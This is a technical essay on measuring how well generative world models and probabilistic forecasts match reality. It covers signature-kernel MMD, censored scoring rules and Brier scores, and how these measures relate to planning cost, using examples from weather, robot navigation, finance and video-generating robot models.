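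In the simplest example in *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests*, Alden, Horvath and Issa (2025) compared two random walks in continuous time with volatilities (standard deviations after one unit of time) of 0.2 and 0.3. They added time as a coordinate, drew 128 paths from each process and tested for a difference at the 5% level. The test missed the difference 72.6% of the time with the biased estimate of MMD² and 85.8% with the unbiased one.

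Both walks have an average change of zero, so their true level-1 features are equal. But the averages of 128 paths differ by chance, which adds (0.04 + 0.09)/128, or about 0.0010, to the biased estimate. The real difference first appears at level 2, where S²² averages 0.020 for one walk and 0.045 for the other. It contributes 0.025², or about 0.0006, which is less than the chance difference adds at level 1.

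Multiplying the positions by 3, but not the times, multiplies the level-1 noise by 9, to 0.009, and the level-2 difference by 81, to 0.051. After this change, the test missed the difference only 2.0% of the time with the biased estimate and 6.6% with the unbiased one. False alarms stayed near the intended 5%.

Alden and colleagues then repeated the comparison for paths with four random coordinates plus time, in which every volatility differed by 0.1. The table shows how often the test missed the difference for the original paths and for the paths multiplied by 2.

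| Paths per sample | Biased, original | Biased, × 2 | Unbiased, original | Unbiased, × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86.6% | 61.4% | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| 64 | 82.0% | 28.9% | 89.1% | 72.8% |
| 128 | 73.5% | 6.9% | 84.5% | 42.6% |
| 256 | 49.3% | 0.1% | 67.1% | 4.4% |

Without scaling, even 256 paths from each process left the test close to a coin flip at best.

The biased estimate does better in every row, but this need not hold in general. As with a Gaussian kernel, the two estimates give the same p-value in a permutation test with equal sample sizes. Alden and colleagues instead set their threshold from pairs of samples that both came from the calmer process. The biased estimate contains an offset that grows with the spread of each sample, so the more volatile process pushes it over that threshold. If the model's paths were calmer than the observed ones, the same offset would make the difference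 harder to detect.

Scaling worked less well when the processes differed in subtler ways. For two models of changing volatility, the test missed the difference 90.2% of the time. Scaling began to help only at a factor of about 3.5, and the misses fell to zero at 5.5. A third pair of processes had nearly the same mean and variance at the end of the path but differed in the third moment. With 128 paths, the test missed this difference 94.6% of the time, and scaling alone didn't help. Standardising the paths, using a Gaussian static kernel and applying a lead–lag transformation together cut the misses to 28.8%, and adding scaling cut them to 21.0%. The lead–lag transformation pairs the series with a copy of itself one step behind. For the series and its copy, the difference between S¹² and S²¹ is the sum of the squared steps, so it measures how rough the series is even when its net change is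 zero.

No setting worked for every pair, so Alden and colleagues recommend tuning the scale and the other choices on one part of the data and running the test on the rest. They did this with ten years of returns on five technology shares and five consumer shares, cut into windows of 15 trading days. They estimated that the test would miss a difference 99.0% of the time with the raw returns. After they tuned the choices on 80% of the windows, a permutation test on the other 20% rejected the hypothesis that the two groups have the same distribution.

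### Weather forecasts

Dodson and Dutta prove that the kernel score with a signature kernel is strictly proper if the static kernel is characteristic, the paths stay in a compact region, and time and a starting point are added to each path. They applied it to 15-day forecasts for 2020 from WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark.

The signature score mostly agreed with standard scores. NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, scored better than the European weather centre's ensemble on nearly every variable, as it did with CRPS. The most interesting disagreement was over FuXi, a machine-learning model that Dodson and Dutta compared with the average of the European ensemble. FuXi's wind speeds outside the tropics scored worse on squared error at long lead times but better on signature distance over long paths. They take this as a sign that FuXi's winds change more realistically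 over time.

They don't rule out a simpler explanation. Squared error at day 12 depends only on day 12, whereas the signature distance for a 12-day path also includes the first eleven days. A model that starts well and finishes badly can therefore still score better on the signature distance. Dodson and Dutta give this explanation for a different variable, where the models' ranking reversed between early and late lead times on the standard scores but not on the signature score.

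Dodson and Dutta also trained a generative network with the score to forecast the height of an atmospheric pressure level 2 to 15 steps ahead. Its CRPS, divided by the standard deviation of the observations, rose from 0.29 at 2 steps to 0.55 at 10 and 0.59 at 15. If the observations follow a bell curve, climatology, the forecast that uses only historical frequencies, gets 1/√π, or about 0.56. By that standard, the network was barely better than climatology at 10 steps and slightly worse at 15. Dodson and Dutta use a looser standard, treating values well below 1 as better than climatology. The network was small and had six years of training data, so this result shows little about the score itself.

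### Detecting lost correlation

Nobody knows the true distribution of real weather, so real data can't show whether a measure penalises a particular error. Redhead and colleagues, who propose measures that concentrate on extreme outcomes, built a synthetic test for this. Their true process has several variables that follow smooth random curves, correlated with each other and over time. They scored the true process and three altered versions as forecasts: one without correlation over time, one without correlation between variables, and one with sudden jumps added. The table shows each score as a multiple of the true process's score, with the standard deviation over five random seeds.

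| Measure | Truth | No correlation over time | No correlation between variables | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 2.07 ± 0.05 |
| Energy score | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.01 | 2.93 ± 0.08 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 1.00 ± 0.33 | 1.33 ± 0.33 | 1.33 ± 0.33 | 16.67 ± 0.67 |
| MMD, signature kernel | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 1.06 ± 0.06 | 1.08 ± 0.05 | 1.88 ± 0.13 |

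Redhead and colleagues conclude that the standard scores fail and the signature kernel succeeds, but their evidence for the signature kernel is weak. When the forecast had no correlation over time, the signature MMD rose by 0.06 and the Gaussian MMD by 0.33. Both gaps were about one standard deviation, so with a single seed the broken forecast could easily rank above the truth. The Gaussian figures are also all multiples of a third, which suggests the ratios come from values rounded to a single digit.

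The ratios also don't show which measure is more sensitive. A perfect forecast has an MMD close to its noise floor, so a small error can raise it by a large percentage, whereas the energy score of a perfect forecast is well above zero, so the same error barely changes the ratio. Relative to its own noise, the energy score detected lost correlation between variables at least as well as the signature MMD, with a gap of about two standard deviations.

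The energy score's exact 1.00 seems to contradict Huang's video benchmark, where the score detected incoherent futures made up of predictions that were accurate at each frame. Part of the explanation is that Huang computed the energy score on whole trajectories, while Redhead and colleagues describe the standard scores as averages across time steps, which can't reflect a loss of correlation over time.

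Even on whole trajectories, the energy score's penalty for missing the correlation between steps can be small. Strict propriety ensures that a wrong forecast has a worse expected score than the truth, but it sets no minimum difference. Suppose a path has 100 steps, each value has variance 1, and the correlation between values is 0.5 for neighbouring steps and halves with each further step. A forecast with the right distribution at each step but no correlation between steps raises the expected energy score by only about 0.08%. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, the increase is about 1%. In Huang's benchmark, the model that drew a new branch in every frame scored 17% worse than the truth.

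As Zhu and Shao's theory suggests, distances between long, weakly correlated paths mostly reflect the total variance, and removing the correlation doesn't change that variance. Switching branches does change the distances, because two coherent futures are either close together or far apart, while two that switch branches are nearly always in between.

The signature score has the same limitation, because its theorem also establishes only which forecast is optimal. The size of the penalty for a wrong forecast depends on how much weight the kernel gives to the signature level where the error occurs. Signatures have the advantage that an evaluator can change this weight by rescaling the path, if there are enough data to tune the scale.

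A more direct remedy is to add a penalty for the dependence that matters. In *MUNDO*, Delefosse, Tavernier and colleagues (2026) train a generative model to fill in the missing moments between widely spaced observations of weather and other physical systems. On some of the spatial systems, training on the energy score alone produced too much fine-scale variability. They added a term based on the variogram, which compares how much values one, two and four grid cells apart typically differ in the forecast and in the outcome. The variogram term is proper but not strictly proper, so adding it to the energy score keeps the true distribution as the unique optimum while penalizing excess fine-scale variability more heavily.

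## Can the measure see rare or costly outcomes?

Rare failures also need a more direct measure, because their weight in MMD² is the square of their probability.

### The square of a small probability

Suppose a model generates trajectories from a distribution p₀. Reality does the same most of the time, but with probability ε it takes another branch, R, that the model leaves out. The true distribution is then

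p = (1 − ε) p₀ + ε R

Mean embeddings are averages, so they mix in the same proportions. The difference between the embeddings of reality and the model is ε times the difference between those of R and p₀, and squaring its length gives

MMD²(p, p₀) = ε² MMD²(R, p₀)

If a model is correct except that it misses an outcome with probability ε, the squared MMD between reality and the model is exactly ε² times the squared MMD between the missed outcome and the model's predictions, for any kernel. For example, suppose a model predicts that robots pass at −1 or +1 with equal chance, and real robots do so except in 1% of runs, when one skids into a wall at 2.08. For a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, the squared MMD between the wall and the ordinary outcomes is 1.00, so the squared MMD between reality and the model is 0.0001. With n samples from each, the biased estimate has a noise floor of 0.865/n, its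 average value when both sets of samples come from the model. This falls to 0.0001 only at about n = 8,600. Even then, a permutation test at the 5% level would reject the model only about one time in ten. Rejecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 40,000 samples from each.

A squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel is never more than 2, so a 1% branch adds at most 0.0002 (2 × 0.01²), whether the robot scratches its paint or drives off a cliff. The energy distance has no such cap. If the wall were at 100 instead of 2.08, the energy distance between reality and the model would be 0.02, and the noise floor would fall to that level at about 300 samples a side. But the energy distance helps only if the costly outcome is far from the safe ones in the recorded coordinates, and a route that clips the obstacle may be a few centimetres from a safe one.

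If the model includes the branch but gives it probability δ, the factor becomes (ε − δ)². When ε is 1%, a model that puts the skid at 2% therefore gets the same MMD² as one that rules it out, although only the second would let a planner ignore the wall. The logarithmic score, where it can be computed, distinguishes them, because it is infinite for the second model once a robot skids, while the first model's expected excess is only 0.003.

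A failure's expected cost is its probability ε times the cost of the damage, so a failure that is ten times rarer and ten times more expensive matters just as much to an owner who pays for the damage. But the squared MMD it produces is a hundred times smaller, because squared MMD scales with ε².

Statisticians who fit models by minimising MMD count this as an advantage, because they usually regard the rare branch as bad data. *Estimation of copulas via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2020) uses the bound that, for a kernel that never exceeds 1, replacing a share ε of a distribution with anything else moves it by an MMD of at most 2ε. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (2019) shows that the error of the fitted model, measured in MMD, is then of order 1/√n or ε, whichever is larger. About √n outliers among n observations therefore do little harm. For 10,000 runs, that is about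 100 outliers, or 1%. *Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (2025) contrasts this with maximum likelihood, where one outlier can ruin the estimate. This robustness is useful if the odd trajectories come from a broken sensor, but if they are real crashes, they have just as little effect on the fitted model.

Rare failures are diluted less when the context predicts them and the evaluator scores each context separately. Suppose all the skids happen on ice, which covers 2% of contexts, and half of the robots on ice skid. The overall skid rate is still 1%, but the squared MMD averaged over contexts is 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, fifty times the pooled value.

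### Counting the failures

An evaluator who already knows that skids matter can count them. If each real run has a 1% chance of a skid, 1,000 real runs contain ten skids on average, and the probability that they contain none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The model generates none. With equal numbers of real and generated runs, six observed skids against zero are significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, and about 800 runs on each side produce six or more 80% of the time. MMD needed fifty times as many runs.

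The advantage remains even when the evaluator has a long list of failures to test for. Testing for twenty kinds at once, with the threshold divided by twenty, requires ten observed skids instead of six, and about 1,250 runs a side. MMD can detect failures that nobody thought to list, so it is worth computing as well, but at the sample sizes most evaluators have, its sensitivity to one that occurs in 1% of runs is very low.

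Counting also bounds the rate of an outcome that never appears in the sample. If 1,000 rollouts contain no skid, the model's skid rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and so below the true rate of 1%. An MMD below the noise floor gives no such bound.

Both approaches square the error in the probability, so they differ because of the noise. Labelling every run "skid" or "no skid" removes the variation between left and right, which is irrelevant to skids and makes up most of the noise in the ordinary MMD.

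### Scoring only the disasters

Comparing the models only in contexts where the failure happened does not have the same effect, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a random part, with a total variance of 1. One forecaster knows the predictable part, another knows only the overall distribution, and a third, the "extremist", knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to it. The table shows the average absolute error over all 10,000 cases and over only those with outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%.

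| Forecaster | Error, all cases | Error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Knows only the overall distribution | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

If forecasts are judged only on the cases where an extreme outcome occurred, a forecaster who always predicts calamity does best. Probabilistic scores have the same problem. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, explain that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast is the true distribution reweighted towards the high-weight outcomes, rather than the true distribution itself. If only crashes count, for example, the best forecast gives a crash a probability of one, however unlikely a crash really is.

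One fix is to reweight the forecast in the same way, so that the evaluator compares the crashes that happened with the model's distribution of crashes. The resulting score is proper, but it ignores how often the model predicts a crash. A model that gives crashes a 50% probability scores the same as one that gives them 1% if their predicted crashes have the same distribution. Allen and colleagues also note that the score is undefined when no ensemble member reaches the region of interest. With 20 rollouts and a 1% failure rate, a perfect model's score is undefined 82% of the time.

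### Censoring

Censoring preserves the probability of a failure as well as the shape of its distribution. The evaluator chooses a region of interest, replaces every trajectory outside it with one fixed point, called the pivot, and applies an ordinary score. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a vase of one silver, two orange and three blue balls. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. He believes the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while Pam believes it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Pam is closer to the truth, at 0.116 against Jim's 0.318, because she is right about the blue balls. Censoring merges orange and blue into one outcome, "not silver". Jim's divergence then falls to 0, because he has the chance of winning exactly right, and Pam's falls to 0.070.

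de Punder and colleagues prove that if the original score is strictly proper, the censored one is strictly locally proper. Its expected value is best exactly when the forecast gives every event inside the region its true probability, and what the forecast says about the rest has no effect. For a kernel score, the expected excess is the squared MMD between the two censored distributions.

In the skidding-robot example, censoring helps mainly by reducing noise. If the region is everything beyond 1.5 and both ordinary outcomes are replaced by −1, the squared MMD between reality and the model is 0.0002, only twice as large as before. But the noise floor falls from 0.865/n to 0.039/n, because ordinary robots no longer differ from each other. The noise floor therefore equals the squared MMD at about 200 samples a side instead of 8,600. Unlike a count, the censored MMD would also detect a model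 that predicts the right number of skids in the wrong places.

Allen and colleagues had reached much the same construction for kernel scores in a different way, by transforming forecasts and outcomes with a function before applying the kernel. If the function sends everything outside the region to one point and leaves the rest alone, the result is the censored kernel score. For a single number and a threshold, this means raising every value below the threshold to the threshold and then computing the CRPS.

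The pivot must not coincide with an outcome that matters, or the score will confuse ordinary trajectories with failures. Redhead and colleagues, who combine censoring with signature kernels, use the average path of the training data as the pivot and argue that it falls outside each of the regions they study. This choice would fail for the robot with an obstacle, because the average of the left and right routes is a collision. If the region is "collisions", censoring would replace every safe route with a collision, and a model that always predicted that collision would get a censored MMD of 0. Any typical left-hand route would work as the pivot instead.

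De Punder and colleagues compared censoring with the method that reweights the forecast, using financial, inflation and temperature forecasts. They counted how many of six candidate forecasting methods remained after a procedure removed those significantly worse than the best. For one-day forecasts of large losses on the S&P 500, the reweighted scores left on average 2.38 times as many candidates as the censored scores. The ratio fell to 1.20 when they added a separate score for the probability of reaching the region. Much of censoring's advantage therefore comes from keeping that probability.

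A focused score still can't establish what lies beyond the data. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that any proper scoring rule can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in tail behaviour. Mixing a tiny share of a much heavier-tailed distribution into the true one gives the mixture the heavier tail but barely changes the expected score. For kernel scores, the dilution formula gives this change, with ε as the share. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) adds that a set of scores that only distinguished correct tails from incorrect ones would not help rank two imperfect forecasters. These results concern how fast probabilities shrink as values grow towards infinity. They don't prevent a score from checking the probability of a collision, a fixed event that will eventually appear in the log.

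### Portfolios and server capacity

Redhead and colleagues tested whether censoring changes which model an evaluator would choose. Their weight function has a soft edge. Each path gets a utility U and a weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U − τ)))

where τ is a threshold, often the 95th percentile, and β sets how sharp the edge is. The path counts as itself with weight w and as the pivot with weight 1 − w. One version of U measures how unusual a path is compared with the training data. The other versions come from a task, such as the return on a portfolio adjusted for its risk, or the cost of having too much or too little server capacity.

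They then simulated decisions based on 96-step forecasts from pretrained time-series models. One task was to divide money between currencies, and the other was to reserve capacity for a cloud service. Each task had four settings for risk or cost and five random seeds, which makes 20 trials. The table shows how often each score picked the model whose forecasts led to the best decisions.

| Score | Portfolio | Capacity |
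|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Energy score | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Quantile loss | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Variogram score | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Signature MMD | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Censored signature MMD, unusual paths | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Censored signature MMD, matched to the task | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the portfolio example, concentrating on unusual paths was no better than not censoring at all. Only the version that used the investor's own utility to define the region found the right model. This is partly by construction, since the same utility also defines the quality of the decision, but an evaluator who knows the task can define the region the same way.

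Censoring was unnecessary on capacity, where the variogram score and the quantile loss (which penalises errors in chosen percentiles of the forecast) also picked the right model every time. Both also ranked the full list of models better, with rank correlations with the true order of 0.92 and 0.78, against 0.42 for the task-matched score. The 20 trials share one dataset and one set of models, so they are closer to one comparison repeated with variations than to 20 independent ones. The evidence for task-matched censoring therefore comes mostly from one portfolio dataset.

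### Storms

The second experiment used real rare events from *EWELD* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset with six years of electricity readings, taken every 15 minutes, from 386 businesses in three cities in southern China. It includes 5,741 extreme weather events, classified by measurements such as wind speed. A tropical storm, for example, has winds of 39 to 54 miles per hour, and a typhoon has winds of 73 to 93.

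Redhead and colleagues ranked the forecasting models by a Brier score for whether the event occurred, then measured how closely the ranking from each of the other scores agreed with that ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

| Event | Number | CRPS | Quantile loss | Signature MMD | Censored, matched to load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
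| Tropical storm | 5 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Severe tropical storm | 5 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Typhoon | 3 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Rain shower with wind | 3 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Thunderstorm with wind | 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Rain shower | 16 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Thunderstorm | 17 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Both signature scores agreed with the Brier ranking much better than CRPS did. The evidence for censoring is weaker. The censored score agreed better than the plain signature MMD in four classes, by 0.07 to 0.13, and slightly worse in the other three, including typhoons. With six models, reversing one of the 15 pairs changes an ordinary rank correlation of this kind by 0.13, so two models swapping ranks could account for the whole difference in a class.

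Three of the seven classes contain only three events, and no class has more than 17. Redhead and colleagues report standard deviations over five seeds, some of them zero, but these measure only how much the result varies with the models' random sampling, not how much it would change with three other typhoons.

### What a censored score ignores

A censored score can miss large differences between forecasts outside the region. On one benchmark of electrical transformer data, four of the six models got a censored load score of 0.0000, probably because the test period contained no extreme loads. Two of the four had CRPS values of 1.18 and 2.73, so the censored score did not show that one was more than twice as bad as the other at ordinary forecasting. Redhead and colleagues therefore advise reporting a censored and an uncensored score together.

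The censored score also uses the detail of fewer paths. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, only about five of 100 observed paths fall in the region. In a synthetic test of lost correlation, the uncensored signature MMD of a perfect forecast varied between seeds by 5% of its average, while the version censored to unusual paths varied by 23%. An evaluator who chooses the region after seeing the results can also make almost any model look good, so the region, pivot and threshold need to be fixed in advance.

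### A Brier score for a named event

If the evaluator can name the event and recognise it in every trajectory, a Brier score is simpler than either version of MMD. It needs no kernel, pivot or bandwidth, only the share of rollouts in which the event happens and whether it happened in reality. It works with one outcome per context and, unlike a single count, allows for forecast probabilities that differ between contexts. Suppose one model gives skids their true probability of 1% and another gives them zero probability. The first model gets the better total Brier score if skids occur in more than one run in 200, which has a 93% chance of happening over 1,000 runs.

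Censoring is worth the extra choices when the evaluator cares about more than the probability of the event, such as how fast the robot hits the wall or which other robots are nearby when it does. A Brier score doesn't distinguish a gentle bump from a wreck unless the evaluator defines them as separate events.

Small ensembles raise this score too, by r(1 − r)/N on average for N rollouts and a forecast probability r. With 20 rollouts, a perfect forecast of a 1% event gets an extra 0.0005, five times the penalty for ruling the event out. Without a correction, a model that never predicts a skid would have a better expected score than the perfect forecast unless each ensemble had at least about 100 rollouts. Subtracting s(1 − s)/(N − 1), where s is the share of rollouts with the event, removes the bias.

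## Does a smaller discrepancy mean a more useful world model?

A planner uses a world model to estimate what each plan would earn, and the definition of MMD limits how wrong that estimate can be. MMD is the largest gap in averages that any function with norm at most 1 can produce. A function f with norm ‖f‖ can therefore produce a gap at most ‖f‖ times as large:

|E f(x) − E f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · MMD(p, q)

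Here x is a real trajectory under some plan, y is a rollout under the same plan, and f is the return, meaning the total reward minus any penalties. A single MMD value bounds the error for every return function, including those for tasks not yet defined.

A bound on the MMD also limits the return lost by choosing a plan with the model. If the MMD is at most ε for every plan under consideration, each plan's estimated return is within δ = ‖f‖ε of its true return. The model can overestimate the plan with the highest estimate by up to δ and underestimate the truly best plan by up to δ, so choosing the former loses at most 2δ.

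In the earlier example, robots pass at −1 or +1 and a model predicts a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a robot at sideways position t gets a penalty of exp(−t²/2) for being near the obstacle. This function is the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 centred on 0, so its norm is 1 and the limit on the error is the MMD itself. The average penalty is 0.607 for the real robots and 0.707 under the model. The error of 0.100 is within the limit of 0.209, the square root of the MMD² of 0.044. Most papers report MMD², so a reader who forgets to take the square root would get a limit nearly five times too small.

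### Costs with sharp edges

Now suppose that a robot gets a penalty of 1 if it passes within 0.5 of the centre and 0 otherwise. None of the real robots get the penalty, but 38% of the bell curve's rollouts do. The error in the average penalty is therefore 0.38, which is well above 0.209, because the limit doesn't apply to this penalty. No function f with a finite norm can jump from 0 to 1 at the collision threshold, because its values at two trajectories differ by at most ‖f‖√(2 − 2k(x, y)), which shrinks to 0 as the trajectories get closer.

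Softening the edge helps only if the cost changes gradually. If the cost rises from 0 to 1 over a distance w much shorter than the bandwidth σ, its norm is at least about σ/w. With a bandwidth of 1 metre and a cost that rises over 1 centimetre, the norm is at least about 100, so an MMD of 0.01 doesn't rule out an error of 1.

A smooth bump exp(−t²/(2s²)) shows how the bandwidth should relate to the cost. In one dimension its squared norm is

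‖f‖² = s² / (σ√(2s² − σ²))

which is finite only if s is greater than about 0.71σ. A kernel much narrower than the bump has the opposite problem. With s = 5σ, the squared norm is 3.6 in one dimension, but a similar bump in all 24 coordinates of a route has a squared norm of 3.6²⁴, or about 2 × 10¹³. The limit is only informative when the bandwidth is close to the scale on which the cost varies.

The form of the return also determines which MMD matters. If the return adds up a reward r for each separate state, its error is at most ‖r‖ times the sum of the MMDs at the individual time steps. Dependence between time steps then makes no difference to a plan that fixes its actions in advance. A collision penalty that applies once per run depends on the whole trajectory, because two steps inside the obstacle incur the same penalty as one, so the evaluator has to compare whole trajectories. Path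 length depends on pairs of successive positions, so comparing transitions is enough.

### Plans that the log doesn't contain

The limit applies to a plan only if the evaluator knows the MMD for that plan, and a log contains only the plans that somebody chose. If every logged robot steered well to the left of the obstacle, a model can match these runs perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when a robot steers straight ahead. A policy is a rule that chooses actions from what the robot observes, and policy shift is the mismatch between the policy that produced the data and the one under consideration. Neither a better kernel nor a larger sample from the same log removes this mismatch. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because a planner that searches for high estimated returns tends to find plans whose returns the model overestimates.

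In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from rewards, researchers have used limits of this kind to design algorithms. A well-known example from 2020 is AMPO, which Shen, Zhao and colleagues, in *Model-based Policy Optimization with Unsupervised Model Adaptation*, built on a lower bound for the real return of a new policy. The bound starts from the return that the policy gets inside the model and subtracts three penalties:

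- the policy shift, measured by how differently the old and new policies distribute their visits over real states;
- the mismatch between the state–action pairs in the real data and those that the new policy produces inside the model;
- the model's error in predicting the next state on the real data.

The second penalty uses an integral probability metric, a distance that, like MMD, is the largest gap between two distributions' averages of any function in some class. AMPO's main version uses functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, which gives the Wasserstein-1 distance. The appendix describes a variant with MMD.

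AMPO reduces the second penalty directly. It trains a dynamics model on real transitions, generates short rollouts, and then adjusts the model's first layers so that real and generated state–action pairs have similar features. The policy learns from both real and generated data. Shen and colleagues report that AMPO needed less real data than the methods they compared it with on six simulated control tasks. They did not penalise the policy shift, because that would discourage the agent from exploring.

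The bound shows which errors matter, but its value is rarely informative. It multiplies the second penalty by the volume of the state space. If a state has 20 coordinates that each range over an interval of length 2, that volume is about a million. The proof also requires the function class to contain the model's transition density as a function of the state and action. For a nearly deterministic model, this function has very sharp peaks, which cause the same difficulty as a collision cost.

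### Better plans from a worse model

Huang's robot simulator provides a test without policy shift, because the steering commands in the training data cover the same range as those available to the planners. From each of 160 starting positions, a planner chose one of 41 commands, and the simulator ran it 768 times. The cost of a run was the length of the route, plus 8 if the robot hit the obstacle. The table shows averages over five random seeds. Unless noted, the planner minimised the average cost over samples from the model.

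| Model | Energy distance to the simulator | Collisions | Route length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.5141 | 55.9% | 1.196 | 5.67 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.1884 | 0.0% | 1.454 | 1.45 |
| Weighted exact routes | 0.0212 | 6.0% | 1.162 | 1.64 |
| Mixture with consistency training, planner uses only the mean | 0.0121 | 55.6% | 1.197 | 5.65 |
| Mixture with consistency training | 0.0121 | 0.25% | 1.163 | 1.18 |
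| Mixture | 0.0026 | 0.25% | 1.162 | 1.18 |
| The simulator itself | 0 | 0.18% | 1.162 | 1.18 |

The fourth and fifth rows show the two planners from the opening example, which used the same trained model. Huang tried two more planners on it. One minimised the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes and collided in 0.16% of runs. The other allowed a predicted collision risk of up to 5% and collided in 0.95%. Because all four planners used the same model, no measure of the model alone can predict these differences.

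The single Gaussian's energy distance is nearly 16 times that of the mixture with consistency training, but planning with it never led to a collision. It can only represent the left and right routes as one wide distribution that covers the obstacle, so it overestimates the risk of steering nearby. As a result, its average route is about 25% longer than the mixture's, which is roughly what the simulator's equations give for steering as far to one side as the range allows.

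The model with weighted exact routes has the opposite error. It finds both routes and their probabilities but leaves out the wobble around them. If the robot starts 0.05 to one side and drives straight ahead, one of its two routes passes 0.19 from the obstacle's centre, just outside the radius of 0.18. A planner given only the exact routes counts this as safe. In the simulator, each step has a sideways wobble with a standard deviation of 0.018, and a robot on that route hits the obstacle roughly four times in ten. The energy distance is small because a wobble of 0.018 hardly changes the distances between routes, but the wobble is larger than the 0.01 clearance.

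The energy distance ranks the Gaussian far below the exact routes, while the planning cost ranks it above them. The planning cost ranking depends on the collision penalty. If both planners' commands stayed the same as the penalty changed, the exact routes would be the better choice at penalties below about 4.9, and the Gaussian would be better above that. Neither distribution changes with the penalty, so no distance between distributions could give the right order in both cases.

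Scoring collision predictions directly doesn't solve this problem either. The Brier score for collisions was 0.346 for the Gaussian and 0.180 for the exact routes, close to the simulator's 0.174. This score averages over all steering commands, most of which no planner would choose, whereas the planner's cost depends on the model's errors near the chosen command.

The energy distance was still a good guide overall. Among the five models that planned with their full predictions, it ranked nine of the ten pairs in the same order as the cost. Once the energy distance was low enough, reducing it further made no clear difference to the cost. The plain mixture's energy distance was less than a quarter of the consistency-trained mixture's, but their costs were 1.1821 and 1.1828, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds.

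### Pixel error and changed actions

Robotics papers on world models that generate video rarely report MMD between trajectories, and many start with pixel error. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) give their model, now called WorldGym, the actions from a recorded run and compute the squared difference between generated and real pixels. They argue that the actions leave very little uncertainty about the video, so a perfect model would reproduce it.

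Squared error is a reasonable measure while a robot arm moves through empty space. But whether a block slips from the gripper can depend on details that no camera records, and squared error then favours a blurred average of the block held and the block dropped. A small object also occupies few pixels, so Quevedo and colleagues compute separate errors for the arm and the objects. Every generated video with an error below 0.02 looked right to human judges. The model imitated arm movements well but had difficulty producing realistic object interactions.

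A recorded run also shows only what happened under the recorded actions. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested other actions by moving the gripper's final pose in recorded trajectories from 54 tasks and recalculating the path to it, which gave 160 new action sequences. No real video exists for these, so three people who didn't know which model had made each generated video looked for impossible interactions, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. The table compares their majority verdicts with each model's fidelity on recorded actions, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic form of squared pixel error for which higher is better.

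| Model | PSNR, recorded actions | Videos with impossible interactions, changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| EnerVerse-AC | 19.17 | 48.12% |
| DreamDojo | 19.27 | 16.25% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.91 | 7.50% |
| Genie Envisioner | 20.72 | 54.38% |
| DreamTrue before post-training | 22.66 | 48.12% |
| DreamTrue after post-training | 23.06 | 6.25% |

The two versions of DreamTrue differ by 0.4 in PSNR, or about 9% in squared pixel error, but one produces almost eight times as many impossible interactions as the other. GE-Sim 2.0 has a much lower PSNR than the first version of DreamTrue but produces far fewer impossible interactions. Recorded runs mostly show successful grasps, so a model that always predicts success does well on those runs.

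The second version had an advantage on this test because post-training had rewarded it for avoiding the same kind of defects. Plausible outcomes can also be wrong. If a model predicted that every perturbed grasp missed and the object stayed on the table, the judges would find nothing impossible.

### Agreement between success rates

A more direct test is to estimate a policy's success rate inside the model and compare it with the true rate. Li and colleagues used three two-armed tasks in a robot simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, each with plain and altered textures. Each of four policies attempted all six combinations ten times, giving 24 success rates from 240 episodes. DreamTrue generated a video from the recorded actions of each episode, and people judged whether the task succeeded in the video.

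The predicted success rates differed from the simulator's by 7.08 percentage points on average, compared with 12.92 for an earlier model, Ctrl-World. The rank correlation across the 24 conditions was 0.937. The average bias was only +0.42 points because errors in opposite directions canceled. The model got 23 of the 240 episodes wrong, predicting success in 12 that failed and failure in 11 that succeeded. Ctrl-World got 39 wrong, predicting success in 26 that failed.

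This test is easier than real use because the reference is a simulator, not a physical robot, and because the policies never saw the generated images. Their actions came from the recordings, so an error in one frame couldn't change a policy's action in the next.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) let policies react to the generated images and compared their success rates with those on a real robot. It tested two policies on three tasks, with 120 rollouts in the model and 120 on the robot for each of the six task–policy pairs. Each model rollout started from the first images of the corresponding real one. The model and robot success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94.

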